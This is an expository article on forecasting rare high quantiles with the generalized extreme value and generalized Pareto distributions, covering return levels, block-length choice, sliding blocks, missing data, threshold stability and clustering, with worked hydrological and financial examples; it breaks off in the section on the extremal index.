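# Forecasting rare high quantiles with the generalized extreme value and generalized Pareto distributions

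## Why rare quantiles need a model of the tail

Extreme value analysis is the branch of statistics for events so large that few or none appear in the record. Hydrologists use it to estimate how high a river can rise, engineers to choose the wind speed a bridge must withstand, and banks to estimate how much they could lose on a very bad day. Usually, someone fixes a small probability, such as 1% in a year, and needs to know the level that will be exceeded with that probability. Most of these estimates use one of two models. The generalized extreme value distribution (GEV) describes the largest value in each block of data, for example the highest flood of each year. The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) describes the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold.

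The *quantile* at level 1 − p is the value that a single observation exceeds with probability p. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, and a one-in-10,000 daily loss is the quantile of daily losses at level 0.9999.

### Return levels and return periods

Hydrologists mostly work with the largest value in a year. The *T-year return level* is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T, or the 1 − 1/T quantile of the annual maxima. T is called the *return period*. *Hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) traces this term to Fuller's 1914 work on American floods. When maxima are taken over blocks of any length, not just years, the general term is the *T-block return level*.

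The name invites people to think that a 100-year flood comes once a century. It has a 1% chance of coming in any given year, and a flood last year leaves this year's chance at 1%, as USGS's *Floods*, a public guide from the US Geological Survey, explains. If the years are independent and the distribution of floods does not change, the chance of at least one exceedance in l years is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^{l}.$$

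For T = 100 and l = 100, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In a century there is roughly a 37% chance of no such flood, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Someone who lives by the river for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. The formula also shows why people need estimates of levels far beyond any record. For a dam to have only a 1% chance of a flood above its design level during a 100-year life, that level must have a return period of about 10,000 years.

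The 63% figure depends on successive values being independent. Volpi and colleagues prove that the average gap between exceedances stays at T even when successive values are correlated, but the gaps become more uneven and exceedances cluster together. In a model process with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring values, the chance of another exceedance within T steps of the last one rose to about 90%.

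### Where the empirical quantile fails

The empirical estimate of a quantile is the value at the corresponding position in the sorted data. With 50 annual maxima, 98% of the sample lies at or below the second-largest value, so the estimate for every probability above 0.98 is the largest value. The 100-year, 1,000-year and million-year levels therefore all have the same estimate.

The largest value also does not correspond to any particular return period. On average, only half an observation in 50 exceeds the true 100-year level, and there is a 61% chance that none does. With 90% probability, the true return period of the largest of 50 independent maxima is between 17 and 975 years, and the data alone cannot narrow that range. Using all of the roughly 18,250 daily measurements from 50 years does not by itself help. If days are independent, a single day exceeds the 100-year level with a probability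 of about 1 in 36,300, so the expected number of exceedances is still about one half.

Statisticians separate two ways in which an estimate goes wrong. *Bias* is the difference between the average of the estimate over many hypothetical samples and the true value. *Variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) combines them:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2}.$$

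Suppose a river's annual peaks follow a Gumbel distribution, a common model for maxima, with location 5 metres and scale 0.5 metres. The true 100-year level is then 7.30 metres. If we estimate it by the largest of 50 annual peaks, the estimate is only 6 centimetres too low on average, but its standard deviation is 64 centimetres, and so is its root-mean-square error (RMSE). The true 1,000-year level is 8.45 metres, and the same estimate is 1.21 metres too low on average, with an RMSE of 1.37 metres. Most of the error therefore comes from variance at 100 years and from bias at 1,000 years.

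The important quantity is the expected number of observations above the level, n × p for n observations. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) defines a level as extreme if it is so high that this number stays bounded as the sample grows. In a simulation in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021), the empirical quantile was strongly biased once the expected number fell below one. Extrapolating from the 90% quantile with a formula for the tail removed nearly all of the bias. This was a favourable case for extrapolation, because the data were heavy-tailed and the method was built for heavy tails.

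Any such extrapolation needs an assumption. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that regions without data contain no information, so a statistical guarantee there has to come from something added to the data. Huang, Nychka and Zhang (2018), in *Estimating Precipitation Extremes using the Log-Histospline*, consider estimating a 100-year level from 50 years of history and conclude that a parametric form for the tail is unavoidable.

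### A good fit in the middle can be a bad fit in the tail

A rare quantile read off a familiar distribution fitted to the whole data set can be badly wrong, even when the fit looks close. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives an example using daily returns on the CAC 40, the main French share index. A fitted normal distribution puts 99.95% of days below a return of 4.5%, while in the data 99.6% of days were below it. This gap of 0.35 percentage points is hardly visible on a plot of the two cumulative curves. But returns above 4.5% occurred on 0.4% of days, eight times the 0.05% implied by the normal model.

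A normal distribution fitted to all the data can misestimate the tail because nearly all days are ordinary, and these days largely determine the mean and standard deviation. Those two parameters then fix the tail, regardless of how the few large values are distributed. The error becomes very large farther into the tail. For 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) gives a fitted mean of 0.031% and a standard deviation of 1.187%. The largest daily loss in that period was 13.84%, nearly 12 standard deviations from the mean. Under the fitted normal distribution, a loss of that size has a probability of about 10⁻³¹ on any given day.

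The same problem occurs with other distributions used for rainfall. Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos (2013), in *How extreme is extreme?*, compared four kinds of tail with the upper part of 15,029 daily rainfall records from around the world, each 50 to 172 years long. Heavier tails fit the observed extremes better than the lighter ones that hydrologists use more often. Fitting a different distribution to all the data would help only if its tail happened to be right, and the middle of the data gives little evidence about that. Extreme value methods fit only the large values, using a formula justified by a limit theorem.

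### The two limit theorems

Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ be independent draws from one distribution F, and let $M_m$ be the largest of them. The probability that $M_m$ is at most x is $F(x)^m$, since all m draws must be at most x. As m grows, this goes to zero for every x below the upper end of the distribution, so to see a stable shape one has to shift and stretch the scale along with m. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, also known as the extremal types theorem, concerns the case where this works. If there are constants $a_m>0$ and $b_m$ such that

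$$\Pr\left(\frac{M_m-b_m}{a_m}\le x\right)=F(a_m x+b_m)^m\;\to\;G(x)\qquad (m\to\infty),$$

and G does not collapse to a single point, then G must be a GEV distribution. The family has a location, a scale and a shape parameter ξ, which decides whether the tail is bounded, exponential or a power law.

Exponential waiting times with mean 1 are an easy check. Their distribution function is $1-e^{-x}$, so with $a_m=1$ and $b_m=\log m$ the middle expression becomes $(1-e^{-x}/m)^m$. As $m$ grows, this tends to $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV with ξ = 0.

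The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns the excess Y − u of an observation over a threshold u, given that the observation is above u. Under the same condition on F there is a scale $\sigma_u$, which depends on the threshold, such that

$$\Pr\left(\frac{Y-u}{\sigma_u}>x\;\middle|\;Y>u\right)\;\to\;1-H(x)$$

as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution, where H is a GPD with the same shape ξ. For the exponential distribution there is nothing to wait for: the chance of lasting another x units is $e^{-x}$ at every threshold.

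Both theorems assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution whose maxima can settle to a limit after rescaling. Maxima of a stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, still have a GEV limit if extremes far apart in time are nearly independent, as Belzile and Davison (2026) explain in *How long should a block be?* The assumption of an unchanging distribution is harder to relax than independence. Gumbel wrote in 1941 that floods can be forecast only if neither the climate nor the river basin changes systematically during the record or the forecast period.

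The closest parallel is the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws from any distribution with finite variance is approximately normal. The theorem for maxima also replaces detailed knowledge of F with a limit, but it only restricts what the limit can be if one exists. Some distributions have none, such as one whose tail probability falls as slowly as 1/log x. This seldom matters in practice, since, as Engelke and colleagues note, a large majority of well-known distributions meet the condition for a limit to exist. A more serious difference is that the limit for averages is always normal, while the shape of the limit for extremes depends on an unknown parameter ξ. The analyst must estimate ξ from the few largest observations, and the answer far out in the tail depends heavily on it.

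Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found the possible limits for maxima in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko made the theory rigorous in 1943. Emil Gumbel promoted the method among engineers and summarised it in a 1958 book. In the early 1970s, as Belzile and Davison (2026) recount in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, attention turned to threshold exceedances, beginning with the hydrologists Todorovic and Zelenhasic in 1970. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 proved the limit theorem, and a 1990 paper by Davison and Smith brought the statistical method into wide use. The method is called *peaks over threshold*, after the early practice of keeping only the highest value in each cluster of exceedances.

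### What the theorems leave open

The limits hold as the block length or the threshold grows without bound, but every real analysis uses a finite value, and neither theorem provides a way to choose it. Short blocks and low thresholds cause bias by including ordinary observations in the fit, while long blocks and high thresholds increase the variance by leaving little data.

The speed of convergence depends on the unknown F. For normal data the limit of the excesses is exponential, with ξ = 0, but convergence is so slow that the shape is negative in practice, and Belzile and Davison point out that a GPD fit to normal data gives a negative ξ. They do not find this alarming, because a slightly wrong ξ can still extrapolate well over the range an application needs.

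In other cases the choice of block length changes the answer greatly. Belzile and Davison's paper on the subject uses 921 daily maximum wind gusts from Cheeseboro in Southern California, the largest of which was 92 miles per hour. With one-day blocks, the fitted GEV puts the 50-year maximum very far above 92. With blocks longer than two days, the fits roughly agree and suggest more moderate extremes.

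*Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) compares two GPD fits to a record of daily rainfall in Venezuela, one with the threshold at the 97% quantile and the other at the 99% quantile. Neither fit looks poor on the usual diagnostic plots, but the return period for a daily total of 410.4 millimetres is about 600 years with the lower threshold and 30 million years with the higher one.

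Such results have led some researchers to distrust long extrapolation. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of a simulated jet stream, warns against inferring return periods longer than n years from n annual maxima. In its fits, the uncertainty in ξ was as high as 600% of the estimate with 50 maxima and 21% with 1,000. This ratio becomes large whenever the estimate is near zero, so the 600% exaggerates the difficulty, but 50 maxima are clearly too few to estimate the shape precisely. Taken strictly, the warning would rule out estimating a 100-year level from a 50-year record, which is what engineers most often need to do.

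Reported uncertainty does not always include the choice of model either. On 26 August 2017, during Hurricane Harvey, 306.58 millimetres of rain fell at Hobby Airport in Houston. Huang and colleagues estimated the return period of that total in several ways. A GPD above a threshold gave 30.5 years, with a 90% confidence interval from 17.0 to 73.3. One version of an extended GPD, which also covers smaller totals and has the same kind of tail, gave 154.5 years, with an interval from 117.6 to 515.6 that does not overlap the first.

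## Block maxima and the generalized extreme value distribution

The block maxima method is the older of the two approaches, and hydrologists and climate scientists still use it routinely. It has four steps:

1. Cut the record into consecutive blocks of m observations each.
2. Keep only the largest observation in each block.
3. Fit the GEV to these block maxima, which gives estimates of its three parameters.
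4. Calculate the T-block return level from the fitted distribution.

Blocks for environmental data are usually years. Daily rainfall and river flow change with the seasons, and taking one maximum per year removes that variation, as Simpson and Northrop (2025) explain in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*. They also advise placing the breaks between blocks so that the maxima tend to fall near the middle of a block, because otherwise one long storm can produce the maxima of two neighbouring blocks.

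### The GEV and its return levels

The distribution function of the GEV gives the probability that a block maximum is at most x:

$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

wherever the square bracket is positive. At ξ = 0 the formula takes its limiting form, the Gumbel distribution $\exp\{-\exp[-(x-\mu)/\sigma]\}$. The location μ is the level that a block maximum stays below with probability 1/e, about 37%, and the scale σ sets how widely the maxima spread. If the shape ξ is negative, no maximum can exceed μ − σ/ξ. Analysts often estimate the three parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed maxima most probable.

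Setting G(z) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for z gives the T-block return level:

$$z_T=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(-\log\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\right)^{-\xi}-1\right],$$

or, when ξ = 0,

$$z_T=\mu-\sigma\log\left[-\log\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\right].$$

Suppose a river's yearly peak flows, in cubic metres per second, follow a GEV distribution with μ = 100, σ = 20 and ξ = 0.1. For T = 100, −log(0.99) is 0.01005, and raising this to the power −0.1 gives 1.584. The 100-year level is then 100 + 200 × 0.584, or about 216.8. If ξ were 0, with the same μ and σ, it would be 192.0. The probability that a year's peak exceeds 250 is 1 − G(250), about 0.37%, so a flow of 250 has a return period of about 270 years.

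A return level describes the maximum of a block, while a bank may need a quantile of daily losses. Converting one into the other requires the *extremal index* θ, a number between 0 and 1 whose reciprocal is the average size of a cluster of extremes. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*, use the fact that the maximum of m clustered observations behaves like the maximum of about θm independent ones. This gives $F(x)^{m\theta}\approx G(x)$, where F is the distribution of a single observation. With the parameters above and blocks of 365 days, the level that a single day exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000 is 178.5 if the days are independent and 198.5 if extremes come in pairs on average (θ = 0.5). The return level needs no correction, because the fitted μ and σ already include the effect of clustering.

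### Max-stability

Suppose that yearly maxima are independent and follow a GEV exactly. The largest value in a decade is at most x only if all ten yearly maxima are, which has probability $G(x)^{10}$. In general, joining m blocks into one long block raises G to the power m. This multiplies the term inside the outer braces by m, and that factor can move into the square bracket as $m^{-\xi}$. The result is another GEV with the same ξ and with

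$$\mu_m=\mu+\frac{\sigma(m^{\xi}-1)}{\xi},\qquad \sigma_m=\sigma m^{\xi}.$$

At ξ = 0 the location and scale become μ + σ log m and σ. This property is called *max-stability*, and only the GEV has it. If the short blocks are single observations, m is the block length.

In the river example, the maximum flow over a decade has location 151.8 and scale 25.2. A decade passes without a flow above the 100-year level with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the 90.4% quantile of the decade's GEV is again 216.8. The maximum over a century has location 217.0, almost the same as the 100-year level, which agrees with the 37% chance that a century passes without a 100-year flood.

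Extrapolation with the GEV depends on this rule. Estimating a 1,000-year level from 50 yearly maxima assumes that the rule for longer blocks still holds far beyond the record. The data cannot confirm this at 1,000 years, but they can show whether the rule fails between one block length and a slightly longer one.

### How long a block should be

Choosing a block length involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Bücher and Segers (2017) confirmed this in *Inference for heavy tailed stationary time series based on sliding blocks* by estimating the shape parameter with block lengths from 2 to 50 on simulated series of 1,000 observations.

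Belzile and Davison worked out the cost of blocks that are longer than necessary. They compared two estimates of the GEV parameters, one from m independent GEV observations and one from the largest of them alone. Their overall measure of efficiency, which combines all three parameters, is

$$\frac{1}{m^{1+2\xi/3}}.$$

When ξ = 0, making blocks m times as long leaves 1/m of the information, so going from monthly to yearly maxima leaves one twelfth. About 6% remains when ξ = 0.2, and about 12% when ξ = −0.2. The loss is greater for heavy tails because several of the largest observations then carry information about the tail, and the longer block keeps only one.

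Keeping only the block maxima loses much less precision for high quantiles than for the parameters. With m = 12, the confidence interval for σ from the full sample is about 0.12 times as long as the interval from the maxima. For the level that one in 20 of the original observations exceeds, the ratio is between 0.7 and 0.8. A moderately high quantile usually lies within the range of the maxima, but estimating the original μ and σ requires extrapolating below them. These figures compare only variances and assume that the GEV holds exactly. For a real river, monthly blocks would also require a model of the seasons, which could reduce the gain in precision.

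Belzile and Davison conclude that analysts should use the shortest blocks that give stable results. Analysts usually find these with a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the GEV matches the maxima at a given block length. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* uses such tests in two simulated scenarios. They favoured blocks of 30 to 70 observations in one and 35 to 110 in the other, and the study used 40 in both.

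A GEV that fits maxima well at one block length may extrapolate poorly to longer blocks. Belzile and Davison show this with the maximum of 30 normal draws, for which a GEV is an excellent approximation. When they used the max-stability rule to extend that GEV to the maximum of 300 draws, the tail was visibly wrong, although a different GEV fits the maximum of 300 draws almost perfectly. The best-fitting ξ changes slowly as blocks get longer, but the rule keeps it fixed.

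Their test therefore checks the rule itself. It takes maxima from short blocks, groups them in sets of m, and asks whether the largest value in each set follows the GEV that max-stability predicts from the others. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are with the rule imposed and with the rule relaxed. Belzile and Davison relax it in three ways:

- **One free parameter:** the largest value behaves like the maximum of ωm values instead of m, and the test asks whether ω = 1.
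- **Two free parameters:** the location and scale of the largest value can differ from the prediction, but ξ stays the same.
- **Three free parameters:** the location, scale and shape can all differ.

In their simulations, the one-parameter version detected departures most often, even when the true departure had a different form. The three-parameter version rejected somewhat too often in small samples.

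Belzile and Davison's main example is the Cheeseboro wind gusts, whose 50-year maximum depended heavily on the block length. The 921 daily values cover the 32 days from 1 January to 1 February each winter. The table gives their p-values, and small values are evidence against max-stability.

| Block lengths compared | One free parameter | Two free parameters | Three free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
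| 1 day and 2 days | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 2 days and 4 days | 0.014 | 0.047 | < 0.001 |
| 4 days and 8 days | 0.383 | 0.546 | 0.160 |
| 8 days and 16 days | 0.137 | 0.318 | 0.430 |

Tests of max-stability clearly reject one-day blocks but not four-day blocks. The evidence against two-day blocks is weaker. When Belzile and Davison compared them with eight-day blocks, only the three-parameter version of the test rejected max-stability. Probability plots supported the choice of four days, because the fit from two-day blocks did not quite match the maxima of longer blocks.

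Each 32-day winter window holds eight four-day blocks, so 50 years hold 400. Raising the fitted GEV to the power 400 gives the distribution of the 50-year maximum. Its median is 86.7 miles per hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 83.1 to 105.1. This median is higher than the 50-year return level and corresponds to a return period of about 73 years. The largest gust in the record, 92 miles per hour, exceeds the median, which is not surprising under the fitted model. The record covers about 29 windows, and the model gives a one-in-three chance that the largest gust in 29 windows exceeds 86.7. Allowing for slight clustering, with an estimated θ of 0.82, lowered the median to 85.5.

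For the Thames at Kingston, Belzile and Davison tested 142 annual maxima against two-year blocks. Max-stability implies a location of 341.5 and a scale of 92.4 for the two-year maxima, and a direct fit gave 338.3 and 96.6, both with ξ = −0.06. The p-values were 0.44, 0.63 and 0.14, so there is no strong evidence against using annual blocks. Because the test compares only one-year and two-year blocks, using 71 pairs, it gives only modest support for extrapolating to 100 years.

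Dry spells cause a further difficulty with rainfall data, because they produce block maxima near zero, which push the estimate of ξ upwards. Belzile and Davison studied three-day summer rainfall at Abisko in Swedish Lapland, where heavy rain causes landslides. They censored every maximum below 10 millimetres, using only the fact that it was below 10. Tests rejected seven-day blocks against 28-day blocks, with p-values below 0.001, but did not reject 28-day blocks against the full 12-week season. They then calculated the probability that a season's largest three-day total exceeds 69.9 millimetres, the estimated trigger for landslides. The 28-day blocks gave 0.93% (interval 0.16% to 3.1%) and the seasonal blocks gave 0.77% (0.10% to 3.0%), so tripling the number of maxima hardly changed the upper end of the interval.

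Belzile and Davison recommend starting with the shortest reasonable block and lengthening it until the test no longer rejects max-stability. If max-stability holds at one length, it also holds at every longer one, so testing in this order controls the overall error rate. A short record can still pass because it has too little data to reveal a departure from max-stability. The method also needs a stationary series and can only compare a block length with its whole multiples.

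### Sliding blocks

Fixed breaks between blocks waste data, because if the two largest floods in a record occur in the same year, only one of them enters the sample. *Sliding blocks* avoid this by moving the window forward one observation at a time and taking the maximum at each position. A record of n observations then gives n − m + 1 maxima, compared with about n/m from disjoint blocks. With annual blocks, 50 years of daily data give 17,886 maxima instead of 50. Some of these windows contain the year's second flood but not its first, so both floods affect the fit.

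Most of the 17,886 maxima are repeats of their neighbours, so they carry far less information than 17,886 independent maxima would. The fitting method can still treat them as independent, because each one has the same distribution as an ordinary block maximum. Bücher and Segers proved that, for heavy-tailed stationary series, maximum likelihood has the same large-sample bias with sliding blocks as with disjoint blocks, but a smaller variance. The variance of the shape estimate falls by 18.65%, which is equivalent to having about 23% more blocks, regardless of how strongly the series is correlated over time.

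The gain for return levels is smaller. In their calculation for a very heavy tail, equivalent to ξ = 1, sliding blocks reduced the variance of the 100-block level by 12% and that of the 10,000-block level by 15%, which lowers the standard errors by only 6% and 8%. Sliding blocks also make the estimates less sensitive to the arbitrary choice of block length.

Bücher and Segers also tried the method on daily S&P 500 returns from 1967 to 2016, using blocks of 62 trading days, about a quarter. From each ten-year window they estimated the levels that the next quarter's largest loss should exceed with probability 1/20, 1/40 and 1/80. Over 160 quarters they expected 8, 4 and 2 exceedances and observed 10, 7 and 1. When 4 exceedances are expected, 7 or more would occur by chance about one time in nine. For gains the counts were 7, 3 and 1.

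Seasonal data complicate the argument because, when an analyst joins the summers of successive years end to end, a sliding window can begin in one summer and end in the next. Bücher and Zanger (2021), in *On the Disjoint and Sliding Block Maxima method*, proved that sliding blocks still have a smaller variance than disjoint blocks. The two methods are guaranteed to have equal bias only for stationary series, although their biases differed little in the paper's simulations. The improvement from sliding blocks was large for negative ξ, which is typical of temperature extremes, and small for positive ξ.

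Bias matters less than variance in most of these comparisons. In *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method*, Bücher and Staud (2024) estimated the 100-year level from 50 to 100 years of simulated daily data. Squared bias typically made up about 1.4% of the mean squared error and never more than 12%. This is a favourable case because the data came from a GPD, for which the GEV approximates yearly maxima very well. *Limit theorems for non-degenerate U-statistics of block maxima for time series* (2023) reports a similar pattern across 28 simulated models for estimates of the variance of block maxima.

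Sliding block maxima overlap, which makes uncertainty harder to measure. The bootstrap, a common method, draws new samples at random from the data and repeats the estimate on each. Bücher and Staud proved that resampling the sliding maxima directly gives the wrong answer even for independent data, and in their simulations it substantially understated the variance. They instead cut the record into segments, for example two blocks long, and join the ends of each segment to form a circle. They then take sliding maxima around each circle and resample whole segments. For 40-year windows of daily rainfall at Hohenpeissenberg in Germany, the resulting confidence intervals for the 100-year level were about a third narrower than those from disjoint blocks. Both kinds of interval were first widened because they were too narrow in small samples.

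### Missing observations

When some of a block's observations are missing, its recorded maximum is either correct or too low. Simpson and Northrop illustrate the effect with 50 simulated blocks of 365 exponential observations. The GEV fit to the complete data had location 5.87, scale 0.83 and shape 0.15. After they deleted half of the observations at random, the location fell to 5.12 while the scale and shape hardly changed, so every return level was too low.

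Max-stability can be used to correct for missing observations. If a block has only a fraction f of its observations, its maximum approximately follows $G(x)^f$, which is a GEV with the same ξ. Its location and scale come from the rule above with m replaced by f. Each recorded maximum enters the likelihood with its own f, and the model still has only three parameters. In the example, the correction brought the location back to 5.69.

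Simpson and Northrop simulated 10,000 data sets from each of four distributions, with 50 blocks of 90 observations and about 10% of the values missing. For exponential data, the true 100-block level is about 9.1. The median estimate was 0.22 too low when they ignored the gaps, 0.10 too low with the correction, and 0.12 too low with complete data. However, the correction gave a slightly larger RMSE than ignoring the gaps, 1.25 against 1.19, and the same was true for the other three distributions. The common practice of discarding blocks with too many gaps performed worst, with an RMSE of 2.35 when they dropped every block with more than 10% missing.

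Large gaps in a record matter much more than small ones. Simpson and Northrop analysed 27 years of ozone readings from Plymouth, England, including one year with 105 daily values and another with 50. Those two years had the lowest recorded maxima. Ignoring the gaps gave ξ = −0.28 and a 100-year level of 192 micrograms per cubic metre, while correcting for them gave ξ = 0.00 and a level of 216. Dropping the two years and fitting the usual GEV gave 217, but the upper end of the 95% interval rose from 370 to 658. At Brest, France, where about 9% of values were missing from 162 years of sea-surge records, the correction moved the 100-year level only from 104.2 to 104.5 centimetres.

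The correction assumes that whether an observation is missing does not depend on its size. A flood that destroys the gauge violates this assumption, and the fraction f then understates how much of the tail is missing.

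## Threshold exceedances and the generalized Pareto distribution

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every observation above a fixed level u, so a year with four large floods supplies four values and a dry year may supply none. An observation above u is an *exceedance*, and the amount by which it exceeds u is its *excess*.

### From excesses to a quantile

The analyst starts by fixing u, which has to be high enough for the limit theorem to be a good approximation and low enough to leave plenty of data. Suppose k of the n observations lie above it. Subtracting u from each of these gives k excesses, and the model for them is the GPD:

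$$H(x)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi},\qquad x>0,$$

wherever the bracket is positive. At ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential distribution, $1-\exp(-x/\sigma_u)$. The GPD has no location parameter, because the threshold does that job, so there are only two numbers to estimate. The scale σ_u sets the size of a typical excess, and the average excess is σ_u/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. With a negative ξ, no observation can exceed u − σ_u/ξ.

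The fitted GPD describes an observation only once it is above u. The probability of getting there is the *exceedance rate* ζ, which the analyst estimates by k/n. Multiplying the two gives the tail of a single observation:

$$\Pr(Y>x)=\zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi},\qquad x>u.$$

Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the quantile at level 1 − p:

$$x_p=u+\frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{\zeta}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right],$$

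or $x_p=u+\sigma_u\log(\zeta/p)$ when ξ = 0. The formula holds only for p smaller than ζ, since the model contains nothing about values below the threshold.

In a hypothetical record of 10,000 daily flows of a small river, 200 exceed the threshold u = 50 cubic metres per second, so the exceedance rate is ζ = 200/10,000 = 0.02. If the fit gives σ_u = 10 and ξ = 0.1, then for the 0.9999 quantile, p = 0.0001 and p/ζ = 0.005. Raising this to the power −0.1 gives 1.699, so the quantile is 50 + (10/0.1) × (1.699 − 1), or about 119.9. With ξ = 0 and the same scale, it would be 103.0.

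The tail formula can also be used to find the probability of exceeding a given flow. A flow of 150 is 100 above the threshold, so the term in brackets is 1 + 0.1 × 100/10 = 2, and the probability of a higher flow on a given day is 0.02 × 2⁻¹⁰. That is about one day in 51,200, or one in 140 years, estimated from a 27-year record.

The error in ζ has little effect on the 0.9999 quantile. If the days are independent, a count of 200 has a standard error of about 14, or 7%, and changing ζ by 7% moves the quantile by only 1.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shape parameter. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* points out that uncertainty in the shape often makes confidence intervals for return levels alarmingly wide.

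### Threshold stability

Suppose that the GPD holds above u, and consider a higher threshold v. The probability that an observation exceeds v + x, given that it exceeds v, is the ratio of two tail probabilities:

$$\Pr(Y-v>x\mid Y>v)=\frac{\left[1+\xi(v-u+x)/\sigma_u\right]^{-1/\xi}}{\left[1+\xi(v-u)/\sigma_u\right]^{-1/\xi}}=\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma_u+\xi(v-u)}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The right-hand side is again the tail of a GPD. The shape is the same, and the scale has become

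$$\sigma_v=\sigma_u+\xi(v-u).$$

This property is called *threshold stability*, and it is the counterpart for exceedances of max-stability for block maxima. A GPD that is correct above 50 is also correct above 100 and above 200, a level the river has never exceeded. Extrapolation relies on this property.

Raising the threshold in the example from 50 to 70 changes the scale to 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. The exceedance rate falls to 0.02 × 1.2⁻¹⁰ = 0.00323, so about 32 of the 10,000 days exceed the new threshold. The quantile formula then gives 70 + 120 × 0.4155 = 119.9, the same as before. In real data, estimates from two thresholds rarely agree exactly, so analysts plot them over a range of thresholds to see whether they stabilize.

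The average excess follows the same rule. It is 10/0.9, or 11.1, above a threshold of 50 and 12/0.9, or 13.3, above 70. When ξ is positive, flows that pass a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. The average excess is the same at every threshold for an exponential tail and shrinks as the threshold rises for a bounded tail.

### The Poisson link to block maxima

The GPD and the GEV describe the same tail, and we can derive one from the other by counting exceedances. If each day's value exceeds u independently with probability 0.02, the number of exceedances in 365 days has a binomial distribution with mean 7.3. When the probability is small and the number of trials is large, a binomial count is very close to a *Poisson* count, the standard model for the number of rare, independent events in a period. We write λ for its mean, which here is 7.3 exceedances a year.

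Now take any level x above u. Each exceedance of u also passes x with the GPD's tail probability, so the number of days in the year above x is again Poisson, with mean

$$\Lambda(x)=\lambda\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The year's maximum is at most x if this number is zero. A Poisson count with mean Λ is zero with probability $e^{-\Lambda}$, and therefore

$$\Pr(M\le x)=\exp\left\{-\lambda\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

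This is a GEV with the same shape ξ. Moving λ inside the square bracket gives its other two parameters:

$$\mu=u+\frac{\sigma_u(\lambda^{\xi}-1)}{\xi},\qquad \sigma=\sigma_u\lambda^{\xi}.$$

In the other direction, σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ) and λ = [1 + ξ(u − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

For the river, 7.3 to the power 0.1 is 1.220, so the yearly maximum has μ = 72.0 and σ = 12.2. The return-level formula for the GEV then gives a 100-year level of 72.0 + 122.0 × 0.584, or about 143. With the GPD, a 1% chance of an exceedance in a year requires Λ(x) = −log(0.99) = 0.01005, and solving for x gives 143.2. The two results must agree because the equations are equivalent. Starting from the threshold of 70, with 1.18 exceedances a year and a scale of 12, also gives μ = 72.0.

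Separate GEV and GPD fits to real data would not agree this closely, because the GEV fit would use 27 yearly maxima, the GPD fit would use 200 exceedances, and each has its own approximation error.

The derived GEV is valid only above u. For a year without exceedances, the model implies only that the maximum is below 50. The probability of such a year is $e^{-7.3}$ in the example, less than one in a thousand, but these years can be common with a higher threshold or a shorter block. Spearing and Hartog (2025) address this problem for heat exchangers in *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment*. Inspectors usually report only the deepest corrosion pit in each tube. Shallow pits are hard to measure, and some come from a different kind of corrosion that stops by itself. Spearing and Hartog assume that the number of pits deeper than u in each tube is Poisson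 and that their excesses follow a GPD. If a tube's deepest pit is shallower than u, the calculation uses only the fact that the tube has no pit deeper than u. The model is still fitted to block maxima, but the threshold keeps the shallow pits from distorting the fit.

Belzile and Davison describe the common source of both models as a Poisson process of points in a plane, with time on one axis and size on the other. Its parameters do not depend on any threshold. If $E_1, E_2, \dots$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, the r-th largest value of a year is

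$$\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(E_1+\dots+E_r)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

With r = 1 this is the yearly maximum. With r = 2 and r = 3 it gives the second- and third-largest values, which a block maxima analysis discards and a threshold analysis keeps if they exceed u.

### Clusters and the extremal index

The counting argument assumed independent days. A river in flood today will probably be high tomorrow, so exceedances arrive in clusters. The extremal index θ, the reciprocal of the average cluster size, measures this clustering. *Modelling Time Series Extremes* (Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, 2012) gives another definition, equivalent under mild conditions, in which θ is the probability that an exceedance is the last in its cluster. Both definitions are limits as the threshold rises. Independent data have θ = 1, and θ = 0 occurs only in pathological cases.

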